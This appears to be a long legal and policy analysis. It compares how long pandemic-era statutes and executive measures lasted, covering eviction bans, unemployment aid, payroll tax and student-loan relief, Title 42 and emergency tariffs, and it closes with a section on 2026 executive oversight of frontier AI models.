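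Federal officials had rarely used this section since Congress passed it in 1944, and never to stop evictions. They had mostly used it to quarantine infected people and to ban the sale of animals that carry disease. In 1975, for instance, they banned the sale of small turtles, which can carry salmonella.

The government read the first sentence as a complete grant of power, limited only by the need to control the spread of disease, and the second as giving the agency additional tools without restricting that power. Under this reading, the CDC had to show that evictions spread disease between states. It estimated that 30 million to 40 million people could be at risk of eviction without a ban. Many would move in with relatives or into shelters, where the virus spreads easily, and about 15 percent of Americans who move in a given year go to another state.

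The landlords replied that the government's reading made the second sentence pointless, since Congress would have had no reason to list fumigation and pest control if the first sentence already allowed anything necessary. They argued that the list limits the power, so "other measures" must resemble the examples listed before that phrase. Each example deals with a source of infection, such as a diseased animal or a contaminated object, while an eviction ban regulates a contract between two people who may both be healthy.

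Federal courts disagreed about which side was right. *The Sturm und Drang of the CDC's Home Eviction Moratorium* (Larkin, 2021), a critical account of the ban, attributes the split mainly to whether judges focused on the broad grant of power or read it together with the list. Neither reading fits the whole text, because the government's makes the list nearly redundant and the landlords' is hard to reconcile with a phrase that leaves "other measures" to the agency's judgment.

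### The first Supreme Court ruling

Real estate agents and landlords in Alabama and Georgia brought the decisive case. On May 5, 2021, Judge Dabney Friedrich of the federal district court in Washington struck down the order, then granted a stay, suspending her ruling while the government appealed. Judges deciding on a stay consider how likely the government is to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and the public interest. Friedrich thought the government was unlikely to win but found that the other considerations favored a stay. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, left the stay in place and considered the government's case stronger than she had.

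The landlords then asked the Supreme Court to end the stay. On June 29 they lost 5–4 in the Court's first ruling, *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). Only Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his vote. He agreed with the landlords that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but he voted against them because the ban was due to end on July 31 and he thought the remaining weeks would allow a more orderly distribution of rental aid. He wrote that any longer extension would need "clear and specific congressional authorization (via new legislation)."

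Four other justices had voted to end the stay at once, so five justices apparently considered the ban unlawful. The ban remained in force anyway, and Congress had a month's notice that extending it would probably require legislation.

Congress did not extend the ban. The White House did not publicly ask for an extension until July 29, two days before the ban expired, and said then that the CDC could not act without a new law. House Democratic leaders tried to pass an extension by unanimous consent the next day, but a Republican objected and the House left for its summer recess. State and local governments had paid out only about $5 billion of the rental aid, and the slow delivery of aid that Congress had already approved had become the main practical argument for keeping the ban.

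Under pressure from Pelosi and other Democrats, Biden changed course. On August 3 the CDC issued a new order, set to last until October 3, citing the more contagious Delta variant. Biden acknowledged that the order would probably not survive in court, but said the litigation would give officials more time to distribute the aid. The government's lawyers later played down such remarks as merely an acknowledgment of how five justices would probably have voted in June, according to Howe's *Court lifts federal ban on evictions*.

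### The second ruling and Breyer's dissent

Friedrich thought the new order was virtually identical to the old one but said the D.C. Circuit's earlier decision prevented her from blocking it. The D.C. Circuit again refused to act, and the landlords returned to the Supreme Court on August 20. They won 6–3 six days later, with Kavanaugh and Roberts now siding with them.

The Supreme Court's unsigned opinion in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021) largely adopted the landlords' reading of the statute. The majority added that an eviction affects the spread of disease between states only indirectly, because the tenant would have to move to another state while infected.

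Even if the text were ambiguous, the majority continued, the size of the claimed power would count against the CDC, an argument known as the major questions doctrine. The order covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 million and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and it intruded on landlord-tenant law, traditionally a matter for the states. The justices asked whether the CDC could also require free grocery delivery to sick people, or free computers so that people could work from home. The government had identified no limit on the power beyond the requirement that the CDC consider a measure necessary.

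The majority also thought the case for waiting had weakened since June. Landlords, many of them with modest means, had lost more rent, and the government had had more time to distribute aid. Congress had known it would probably need to act but had not. Citing the steel seizure case of 1952, the majority wrote that agencies may not act unlawfully "even in pursuit of desirable ends."

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, began by noting that the Court was deciding only whether to lift a lower court's stay, not the appeal itself. By its usual standard, the Court should lift a stay only if the lower court had clearly and "demonstrably" erred. Breyer thought it was hard to call the government's reading of the statute demonstrably wrong, since federal appeals courts had divided over it.

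In defense of that reading, he argued that the first sentence plainly covers measures needed to stop an epidemic. Because health officials had used eviction bans before, he added, Congress would probably have excluded them if it had wanted to. In January 1920, for example, during an influenza outbreak, New York's health department forbade landlords to remove sick tenants without its permission. One of the section's main drafters had told Congress in 1944 that the second sentence was meant to expressly authorize inspections and other enforcement steps. Nobody disputed that the CDC could impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. In December 2020, Congress had extended the CDC's order and described it as issued under section 361.

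Breyer also stressed that the pandemic had worsened since June, when fewer than 20 percent of counties would have met the new order's criteria. By late August over 90 percent did, and the country was recording about 150,000 new cases a day. The order protected only people with nowhere else to live, and landlords could challenge a tenant's declaration in court. Landlords stood to lose mostly money, which Congress had provided funds to replace, while infections could not be undone. He objected to deciding such a question in days, without full briefing or argument.

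Breyer's strongest point concerns the standard for lifting a stay, and the majority answered it mainly by insisting that the merits were not close. His historical example is weaker. New York's order protected tenants who were ill, so it was much more like a quarantine than the CDC's ban was, since the ban did not require anyone to be infected. Congress's extension of the ban could support either side. It suggests that legislators accepted the CDC's power, but they renewed the ban for only one month when they could have renewed it for a year. The majority mentioned the extension without discussing whether it amounted to approval.

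### Why the weaker measure lasted longer

The CDC's ban was in force for 355 days, counting the month that Congress added. It lasted nearly three times as long as the ban in section 4024 and covered far more tenants. The measure with the weaker legal basis lasted longer, although statutes are usually expected to outlast executive action.

The statutory ban expired on the date Congress had set, and no court struck it down. Renewing it required another agreement between the parties, which they could not reach in the summer of 2020. The CDC could renew its order with the director's signature. The agency issued the order under Trump and renewed it three times under Biden, when letting it lapse could have brought the agency blame for evictions during the pandemic.

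The courts were also slow to stop the CDC. Tenants stayed protected for most of the 113 days between Friedrich's ruling and the Supreme Court's final decision, because judges were reluctant to end the ban before the appeal was over. Kavanaugh's vote in June alone kept it in place for another month. Biden's gamble on a new order in August gained little by comparison, since that order lasted only 24 days.

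The executive route had drawbacks that the number of days does not show. Landlords and tenants had to plan around a series of short extensions, and tenants who relied on the order could lose protection overnight, as happened with the ruling on August 26. The CDC also lost some of its power for future outbreaks. Before 2020 nobody had tested how far section 361 reached, and an official could reasonably have relied on a broad reading. After the ruling, any new use of the section carries much greater legal risk.

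### Did the bans reduce evictions and infections?

GAO examined eviction filings in 63 jurisdictions in a March 2021 report on housing protections. In the last week of July 2020, as section 4024 expired, the median rate of filings was about 74 percent lower than in the same week of 2019. Filings stayed below 2019 levels for the rest of the year but gradually rose while the CDC's order was in force. The rise was larger in places without a state or local ban. GAO suspected that some tenants did not understand that they had to fill out a declaration.

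These results do not show that the statute worked better. Many courts had closed in the spring of 2020, and states had imposed their own bans, so section 4024 explains only part of the low number of filings in July. Filings are also a poor measure of the CDC's ban, which stopped landlords from removing tenants but not from filing cases. A fair comparison would need records of how many tenants officers removed. Still, the difference between places with and without local bans suggests that the CDC's order alone was not enough to keep landlords from filing.

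The evidence on infection is less certain. Breyer cited estimates used by the CDC that lifting state bans led to more than 433,000 additional cases and 10,000 deaths. Those totals match a study by the public health researcher Kathryn Leifheit and colleagues, who compared states that ended their bans in the spring and summer of 2020 with states that kept them. The researchers adjusted for several other restrictions, including mask rules and stay-at-home orders. But states that let landlords resume evictions early may also have been less cautious in ways the researchers could not measure. The estimated effect seems very large for a policy that directly affected a small share of households.

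Breyer also cited models in which eviction raised the risk of infection by up to 30 percent for some evicted people and those they moved in with. The mechanism is plausible, since respiratory viruses spread in crowded homes. But the models depend on assumptions about how many people landlords would evict and where they would go. Leifheit and her colleagues studied state bans from before vaccines were available, so their results cannot show how many infections either federal ban prevented.

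### The landlords' claim for compensation

In July 2021 several landlords also sued the government for lost rent in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. They argued that the CDC had taken their property by barring them from evicting tenants who did not pay, and that the Fifth Amendment requires compensation for such a taking.

The government had argued for months that the CDC's order was lawful. It now argued that the order was unauthorized, and that officials who act without authority cannot commit the Treasury to pay. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case in 2022.

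In August 2024 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews such claims, reversed the dismissal 2–1. Judge Sharon Prost assumed that the CDC had exceeded its powers but held that an unlawful act can still be "authorized" for purposes of compensation. The test is whether the act is fairly chargeable to the government, which it usually is when officials act in good faith within the normal scope of their duties, unless Congress has expressly forbidden the act.

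Prost relied partly on an 1888 case about a dam. Congress had allowed the secretary of war to take land within a surveyed area, and the Supreme Court held that the government would have to pay even if he had taken some land outside it. She contrasted this with a 1910 case in which an agency kept using a basement after Congress had fixed the total rent for the building. The owners could not recover more because Congress had set an explicit limit. Prost considered the CDC's order closer to the dam case because controlling disease was the agency's job, three justices had found merit in its reading of the statute, and Congress had extended the order instead of forbidding it.

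The government also argued that the ban merely regulated the relationship between landlords and tenants, as rent control does. The court disagreed because the order prohibited evictions for unpaid rent outright. It compared the case to a 2021 Supreme Court decision, which held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms was a taking because it deprived owners of the right to keep people out.

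Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that only Congress can commit public money, so someone harmed by an illegal order should ask a court to block it rather than seek payment afterward. He warned that the government could owe more than $50 billion. That would exceed all the rental aid Congress provided in the two relief laws, although aid that landlords received should reduce what they can claim. Prost answered that Congress had already accepted much of the cost by funding that aid. But under the decision, an agency with no power to spend money can leave the Treasury with a very large debt.

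In June 2025 the full court voted 7–3 not to rehear the case, and the government let its November deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass. The Federal Circuit had held only that the landlords had stated a valid claim, and had sent the case back for further proceedings. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025) goes too far in presenting this as final proof that the ban was an illegal taking. Poist was writing for the National Apartment Association, a landlord group that helped bring the suit. The association expected the two sides to negotiate a formula for damages and told other owners they could join the suit until August 2026.

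Courts may treat state and local bans differently. In August 2026 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a similar suit over bans in Washington State, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*. The judge said appeals courts had recognized that landlord-tenant rules are generally not physical takings.

### The 30-day notice rule

The 30-day notice clause received the least attention of any part of section 4024 in 2020, but it has lasted the longest. Most state courts that have considered the clause have held that it is still in effect. The Colorado Supreme Court, for example, reasoned in 2023 that Congress had set an end date for the ban but not for the notice rule, and that judges could not add one.

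Most courts have also held that the 30-day notice rule applies only to evictions for unpaid rent. The clause itself does not mention rent, so they take that limit from the neighboring clause that imposed the ban. In 2025 the Iowa Supreme Court called it inconsistent to adopt that limit but not the ban's 120-day limit, and held that the notice rule covers only rent that tenants failed to pay during those 120 days. Most courts require landlords to wait out the 30 days before filing a case, but a Virginia appeals court lets them file sooner.

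Federal agencies have changed their positions with each administration. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted its own 30-day rule for some subsidized housing during the pandemic and made it permanent in December 2024. In February 2026, under Trump, HUD moved to revoke the rule without first taking public comment. Opponents sued on March 2, arguing that skipping this step was unlawful. Eleven days later, HUD announced in the Federal Register that it would postpone the change. It then treated the revocation as a proposal, and the plaintiffs dropped their case. Fannie Mae had already withdrawn its guidance on the CARES Act rule in October 2025.

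None of this altered the statute, but it may have affected how many landlords follow it. No federal agency is responsible for enforcing the notice rule, and the Congressional Research Service found no systematic information on how often landlords comply. Tenants who have never heard of the rule are unlikely to raise it in court. Under Biden, HUD estimated that 30-day notices for unpaid rent would prevent 1,600 to 4,900 evictions a year, a small effect compared with that of a nationwide ban.

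Republicans on the House Committee on Financial Services want to delete the clause. In the committee's *Respect State Housing Laws Act* (2026), they attribute the dispute to a drafting error and argue that the notice rule expired with the ban in July 2020. That cannot be quite right, because landlords could not give notice until the ban ended, and a rule that expired the same day would never have applied to anyone. The Iowa court's reading avoids this problem. Democrats on the committee reply that other parts of the CARES Act have explicit end dates but the notice rule does not, and that Trump signed the Act.

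The committee sent its report to the full House on February 25, 2026. On the same day, the Rural Housing Service, an agency of the Agriculture Department, withdrew its own 30-day rule, which it considered unnecessary because the CARES Act requirement "is still in effect."

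## Which emergency measures lasted, and why

The CDC's eviction ban was in force for nearly three times as long as the one in the CARES Act, although people usually expect a statute to outlast an executive measure. One case could be a fluke, but the pandemic produced three more pairs in which Congress and the president tried similar policies. Durability here depends on how long a measure lasts, whether it survives in court and through a change of government, and how often someone has to renew it.

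In all three pairs, the president acted on Saturday, August 8, 2020, after the $600 unemployment supplement had expired and relief talks had stalled. Trump signed three memoranda that day, along with the executive order on evictions. The Tax Adviser reported at the time that the memoranda dealt with unemployed workers, payroll taxes and student loans. Congress had provided no new money or powers for these measures, so each memorandum had to rely on an older statute.

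### Six weeks of disaster money for the unemployed

The CARES Act added $600 to each week of unemployment benefits from March 29 to July 25, 2020. The supplement ended because Congress had set an end date in the Act and the parties could not agree on an extension.

Trump's replacement, Lost Wages Assistance, drew on the Stafford Act, which lets the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) help disaster victims with "other needs." That category normally covers expenses such as funerals and damaged cars. Trump allowed up to $44 billion from FEMA's disaster fund to be spent on payments of $300 a week. The Act required states to cover a quarter of the cost, but they could count benefits they were already paying. Only Kentucky, Montana and Guam chose to add $100 a week of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lost Wages Assistance* (2022).

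Every state except South Dakota joined, as did the District of Columbia and four territories. A week after the memorandum, FEMA (2020) announced that it had approved the first four states. But states had to send the money through the old computer systems that had delayed the $600 payments. Augusta Free Press' *States exhausting $300 LWA payments* reported that 34 states had not started paying nearly seven weeks after the $600 expired. By then FEMA had spent or committed $30 billion and was telling states that it would cover six weeks at most. In most of the country, the weeks the program covered were over before anyone received a payment.

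Lost Wages Assistance paid out $36.5 billion, and most recipients could get no more than $1,800. It left out people whose ordinary benefits were below $100 a week, who tended to have had the lowest wages. An audit of 21 states found $3.3 billion in potentially fraudulent payments and another $403 million paid to people who had not certified, as required, that they were out of work because of the pandemic. FEMA defended using the states' existing systems, saying it had saved time.

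Congress brought the supplement back at $300 a week on December 27, 2020, renewed it once, and let it expire on September 4, 2021. About half the states stopped paying it earlier that summer because their governors thought it discouraged people from working. So even a benefit set by statute can end early in some states if it depends on them to carry it out.

No court stopped Lost Wages Assistance, although its legal basis was open to challenge because Trump had not used the Stafford Act's separate section on unemployment caused by disasters. Congress later treated the program as a normal part of pandemic relief when its December 2020 law let states forgive overpayments to people who were not at fault.

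Of these two measures, the statute did more and lasted longer. The president's program covered only six of the 22 weeks between the two statutory supplements, mainly because FEMA had limited money and only Congress could provide more.

### A tax deferral that employers refused

Employers and workers each pay 6.2 percent of wages in Social Security tax. The CARES Act let employers delay paying their share on wages from March 27 to December 31, 2020. By the end of 2021, they had to have paid half of the total they were allowed to defer, including anything they had paid earlier. They had to pay the rest by the end of 2022.

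Trump's memorandum offered a similar delay for the workers' half, from September 1 to December 31, 2020. It covered people earning less than $4,000 every two weeks and relied on the Treasury's power to postpone tax deadlines after a disaster. In its guidance, the Treasury told employers to collect the deferred tax from paychecks in the first four months of 2021.

Employers deferred about $123.6 billion in payroll taxes in 2020, and about 99 percent of it was their own share, according to the Government Accountability Office (2022). The workers' share, which the president's deferral covered, was roughly $1.2 billion. His deferral ran for less than half as long as the one in the CARES Act and excluded high earners, but those limits cannot explain a roughly hundredfold difference.

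Most private companies declined to take part in the payroll tax deferral. Costco, UPS, FedEx and the House of Representatives all stayed out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Stimulus End Run Fizzles as Firms Spurn Payroll Tax Halt* (2020). The administration then required the deferral for the federal workforce, which DCist called "the one employer the president can control."

Employers had good reasons to refuse. They might owe the tax themselves if a worker left before repaying it, and workers who stayed would face smaller paychecks in the new year. Trump told the Treasury to look for ways to cancel the debt, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that permanent forgiveness required an act of Congress. Congress never canceled the debt, and in December 2020 it only gave workers until the end of 2021 to repay.

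Some of the difference came from the design of the two policies. An employer that deferred its own tax in effect got an interest-free loan, while one that deferred a worker's tax took on a risk so that the worker could have the loan. A statute on the same terms might have failed too, but Congress, unlike the president, could have removed the risk by canceling the tax.

Few firms used the statutory deferral either, though it was large in dollar terms. GAO found that only about 3 percent of employers, excluding the self-employed, deferred any payroll tax. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Most Employers Paid Their Deferred Social Security Taxes* (2025) reports that by July 2024 employers had repaid about $131 billion of the $133 billion in deferrals then on record.

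Both deferrals ended on December 31, 2020, as originally scheduled, and neither lost in court. They were about equally durable by the formal criteria, but the president's version had almost no effect outside the federal government.

### Eight extensions of the student-loan pause

The student loan pause is the best argument for executive action. On March 20, 2020, the Education Department set interest on the loans it held to zero for at least 60 days and let borrowers stop paying for at least two months. A week later, the CARES Act made the pause automatic, extended it to September 30, and counted the skipped payments toward loan forgiveness.

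The Education Department then extended the pause eight times, twice under Trump and six times under Biden, according to the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *Student Loans* (2023). The department described two of those extensions as "final." Counting from its backdated start on March 13, 2020, the pause lasted 1,267 days, until August 31, 2023. The suspension Congress wrote into the CARES Act accounts for 188 of those days.

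The department relied on the HEROES Act of 2003 for many of the extensions. That law, which is unrelated to the relief bill of the same name that the House passed in 2020, lets the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency so that borrowers do not end up worse off. More than 40 million people had federal student loans during the pause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Student Loan Debt Relief in the Context of COVID-19* (2024).

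The student loan pause is also a partial exception to the rule that executive measures cannot create money. Education Next (2023) reported a GAO estimate that the pause cost $102 billion through April 2022. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of another four months at about $20 billion. At those rates, the whole pause must have cost well over $150 billion. The Education Department did not need a new vote in Congress because most of this was interest the government chose not to charge, and the student loan program has appropriations with no fixed dollar limit. FEMA could not do the same with its disaster fund.

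A court challenge was unlikely because the student loan payment pause helped millions of people and harmed few in a way that would let them sue. SoFi, which refinances student loans, did sue in March 2023, arguing that borrowers had no reason to refinance while they owed nothing each month. It dropped the case after Congress set an end date.

Biden's attempt to cancel student debt never took effect, although it relied on the same "waive or modify" wording as the payment pause, which had lasted for years. In August 2022, his administration announced that it would cancel up to $10,000 for most borrowers and up to $20,000 for those who had received grants for low-income students. Several states sued, and on June 30, 2023, the Supreme Court held in *Biden v. Nebraska* that the statute did not allow the cancellation.

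Congress ended the pause in the Fiscal Responsibility Act, the June 2023 deal to raise the federal debt ceiling. Payments and interest were to resume 60 days after June 30, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Student Loans* (2023) calculated as August 29. That was the latest date the department's eighth extension had allowed, so Congress did not shorten the pause, but it barred the department from extending it again without permission. This restriction mattered because the department had twice called an extension "final" and then extended the pause again.

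Congress had ended the COVID-19 national emergency almost two months earlier, on April 10, and the pause outlasted it by 143 days. The department also kept collections on defaulted loans suspended for more than a year after payments resumed, because the June law covered only interest and payments.

### The border order that courts kept alive

The expulsions known as Title 42 began on the same day as the loan pause, March 20, 2020. The CDC used another section of its 1944 public health statute, which lets the government bar people from entering the country to keep out a communicable disease. Border agents expelled migrants without the usual chance to apply for asylum. They carried out about 2.8 million expulsions while the order was in force, but many involved people who had tried to cross more than once.

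Biden kept the order when he took office. In April 2022 the CDC announced it would end the policy in May, but a group of states sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the change because the agency had not first asked for public comment. In November a judge in Washington ruled that the policy was unlawful. The Supreme Court then voted 5–4 to keep it in place while it considered whether the states could defend it.

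The order lapsed on May 11, 2023, when the public health emergency ended, after 1,148 days. The Supreme Court never decided whether it was lawful. For almost all of its last year, the order stayed in force even though the agency that issued it wanted to end it. An executive measure can therefore be hard to reverse once someone with an interest in keeping it finds a sympathetic court.

### Why the Supreme Court rejected the tariffs

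On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on a new use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Under the act, a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad may take certain actions involving foreign property, including actions to "regulate" imports. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs in response to both.

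Six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. When Congress has let presidents set tariffs, it has used words such as "duty" and usually limited the rate or the duration. The government could not name another statute in which "regulate" includes taxing. The 1977 law also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. The verbs listed alongside "regulate," such as "block" and "prohibit," let a president stop transactions but not raise money from them.

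The six justices split over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts applied it, along with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought it unnecessary. Roberts pointed out that no president had used the statute for tariffs in almost 50 years. The government had told the Court that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and Roberts used that number as evidence that Congress would not have granted such a power in vague language.

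Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about what the doctrine is, according to the Congressional Research Service. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power, so a court should demand a clear statement even if another reading of the text is plausible. Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute in context and worries that his version could lead judges to a worse reading. An agency with a strong but imperfect textual argument would have a better chance with Barrett.

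Justice Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate foreign trade and that Congress knew this in 1977, when it reused the wording of an older wartime statute. Two years earlier, an appeals court had upheld President Richard Nixon's surcharge on imports under that wording. Kavanaugh also would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, where Congress often gives presidents more freedom.

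The dissent's best argument is the history, though the majority fairly answered that one ruling from a specialized appeals court does not settle what a word means. The government also had a good argument that it is odd for a statute to let a president ban a product outright but not charge a small tax on it. The majority replied that a tax is a different kind of power, not a milder ban. That makes practical sense because taxing imports, unlike banning them, lets a president raise money without asking Congress.

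The ruling does not affect the older uses of the 1977 statute. Presidents still rely on it to freeze foreign assets and prohibit transactions. Roberts noted in the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that dozens of emergencies declared under the statute are still in effect, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. An executive measure can therefore last for decades if presidents keep renewing it and the statute plainly names the power.

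New uses of old laws are much riskier, partly because of the major questions doctrine. The justices who rejected the tariffs without using that doctrine relied on the neighboring words in the statute, and the landlords had made the same kind of argument against the CDC's eviction ban. Officials who want to do something new under an old law should therefore ask whether it resembles the actions the law lists.

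The votes also suggest that neither party can count on the Court to uphold its president's actions. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against the executive in the final eviction ruling, the student debt case and the tariff case. Kagan and Sotomayor sided with the executive in the first two and against it in the tariff case, while Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh did the reverse. Three cases are too few to predict the next one, but Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably be skeptical of a president of either party who stretches a statute.

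Customs officers had been collecting the first of the tariffs, on Chinese goods, for 382 days when the Court ruled against Trump. He immediately announced new tariffs under a 1974 law that allows an import surcharge of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days, so the immediate practical effect of the ruling was to cap the rate and impose a time limit. His own lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that this law had no "obvious application" to trade deficits.

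### Sunsets and slow courts

The table lists the three pairs alongside the eviction bans, the border expulsions and the tariffs. It shows how many days each measure applied, including the first and last, and splits the loan pause into the part Congress enacted and the later extensions.

| Measure | Form | Days | Result in court | Survived a new president? | Extensions | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
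| $600 unemployment supplement | Statute | 119 | Not struck down | Expired first | None | Sunset |
| Lost Wages Assistance | Executive | 42 | Not struck down | Expired first | None | Limited money |
| $300 unemployment supplement | Statute | 252 | Not struck down | Yes | 1 | Sunset |
| Employers' payroll tax deferral | Statute | 280 | Not struck down | Expired first | None | Sunset |
| Workers' payroll tax deferral | Executive | 122 | Not struck down | Expired first | None | End date in the memorandum |
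| Loan pause under the CARES Act | Statute | 188 | Not struck down | Expired first | None | Sunset |
| Later loan pause | Executive | 1,065 | Not struck down | Yes | 8 | New statute |
| CARES Act eviction ban | Statute | 120 | Not struck down | Expired first | None | Sunset |
| CDC eviction ban | Executive | 355 | Struck down | Yes | 4, then a new order | Supreme Court |
| Title 42 expulsions | Executive | 1,148 | Ruled unlawful, but stayed in force | Yes | Several | End of the health emergency |
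| Emergency tariffs | Executive | 382 | Struck down | Not tested | None | Supreme Court |

The statutes were legally safer, since no court struck one down. But they all ended on dates Congress had set, and none lasted 300 days. Four of the six executive measures lasted at least that long, including the two that the Supreme Court eventually stopped.

The border expulsions and the tariffs are famous partly because they lasted, so relying on them overstates the case for executive action. In the four matched pairs, which include the eviction bans, the statute lasted longer in two and the executive measure lasted longer in the other two. These pairs don't support the claim that statutes last longer, but four pairs from one pandemic can't settle the question.

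The loan pause, the CDC's eviction ban and the border expulsions all survived the change of president from Trump to Biden, who kept each of them for months or years. Biden was willing to reverse Trump on other matters, and on his first day he ended the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall. But ending a pandemic measure meant taking the blame for the evictions, new loan bills or increased migration that followed.

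How long an emergency measure lasts seems to depend less on its form than on what happens when nobody acts. The loan pause had end dates, as the statutes did, but one department could extend it, and the CDC could do the same with its eviction ban. The tariffs had no end date, so they continued until a court stopped them.

Courts were slow to stop the border expulsions and the tariffs, as they had been with the CDC's eviction ban. The expulsions went on for almost six months after the first ruling against them, and the tariffs for almost nine. Kavanaugh warned in his dissent in the tariff case that the government might have to refund billions of dollars to importers, some of whom had already passed the cost on to their customers.

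Congress included sunsets because temporary programs cost less, and because members who disliked the $600 supplement could accept four months of it more easily than a permanent benefit. The CARES Act also made changes with no end date. It rewrote the rules for approving nonprescription drugs, a change legislators had been working on for years before the pandemic, and let people pay for those drugs from tax-free health accounts. Both changes are still law and have not needed renewal.

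## AI in 2026: executive accords and no federal statute

The executive branch has so far led the federal response to AI in 2026. Between June and December, the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of new AI models, forced one company to take two models offline, and persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord. By December 4, Congress had passed no law regulating the companies that build the most advanced systems.

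Congress had legislated on AI, though not on those companies. In December 2025 it ordered the Defense Department to set up a committee to study the likely course of AI and its risks. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies the provision as applying mainly to the government. The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027.

### A voluntary review, then a ban in one evening

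Washington's alarm began with a warning in the spring from Anthropic, a leading AI company, that its model Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to design a review of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

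Under the order, a company can ask whether its new model is powerful enough to be covered. The National Security Agency decides this using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

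The order cites no particular statute, only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws." It hardly needs a specific statute, because it directs federal officials and companies can ignore the whole process without breaking the law. It sets no penalty, and one clause rules out using the review as a basis for mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the administration used a much stronger power. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for every user worldwide, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical account from a free-market think tank. Americans lost access too,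 although the order formally covered only foreigners.

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. It can impose that requirement on a single company by letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified such a letter as the likely basis for the order, which the government had not published. Unlike the June 2 order, export controls carry serious penalties, including a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation.

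Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more critical. One regulation that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not identify any such use. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section fits better because it at least specifies the kind of technology and the kind of remedy. The essay suggested that Anthropic might have avoided the rules through an exception for widely available software.

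Commerce lifted the last of the controls on June 30, before any court had to settle these questions. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Release approval without a licensing law

The review was still formally voluntary, but companies now knew what the government could do to a model it disliked. On June 26, OpenAI said it would comply with the administration's request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that there were about 20 at first. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it should not become "the long-term default." The same day, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos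 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure.

Accounts of who was making these decisions conflict. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said in July that the White House now chose which companies could use the newest models. One of them said future releases to partners would need explicit approval. The article also quotes a White House official who denied this and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies." These accounts can be reconciled, because officials may issue no formal approvals, yet a company that has watched a competitor lose two products in an evening has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

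The requests continued in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

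So release approval can work without a new statute, at least for companies that want to stay on good terms with the government. It is less clear what would happen if a company refused. Officials could send another export-control letter, but the company might challenge it in court. They could also use the government's power as a customer. Before the June dispute, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic sued, and the case was still pending in June.

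Without the text of the review framework, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On September 9, a group of advocacy organizations wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had made a similar complaint in June: "No law. No process. No oversight."

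### From "hoax" to accord in fifteen days

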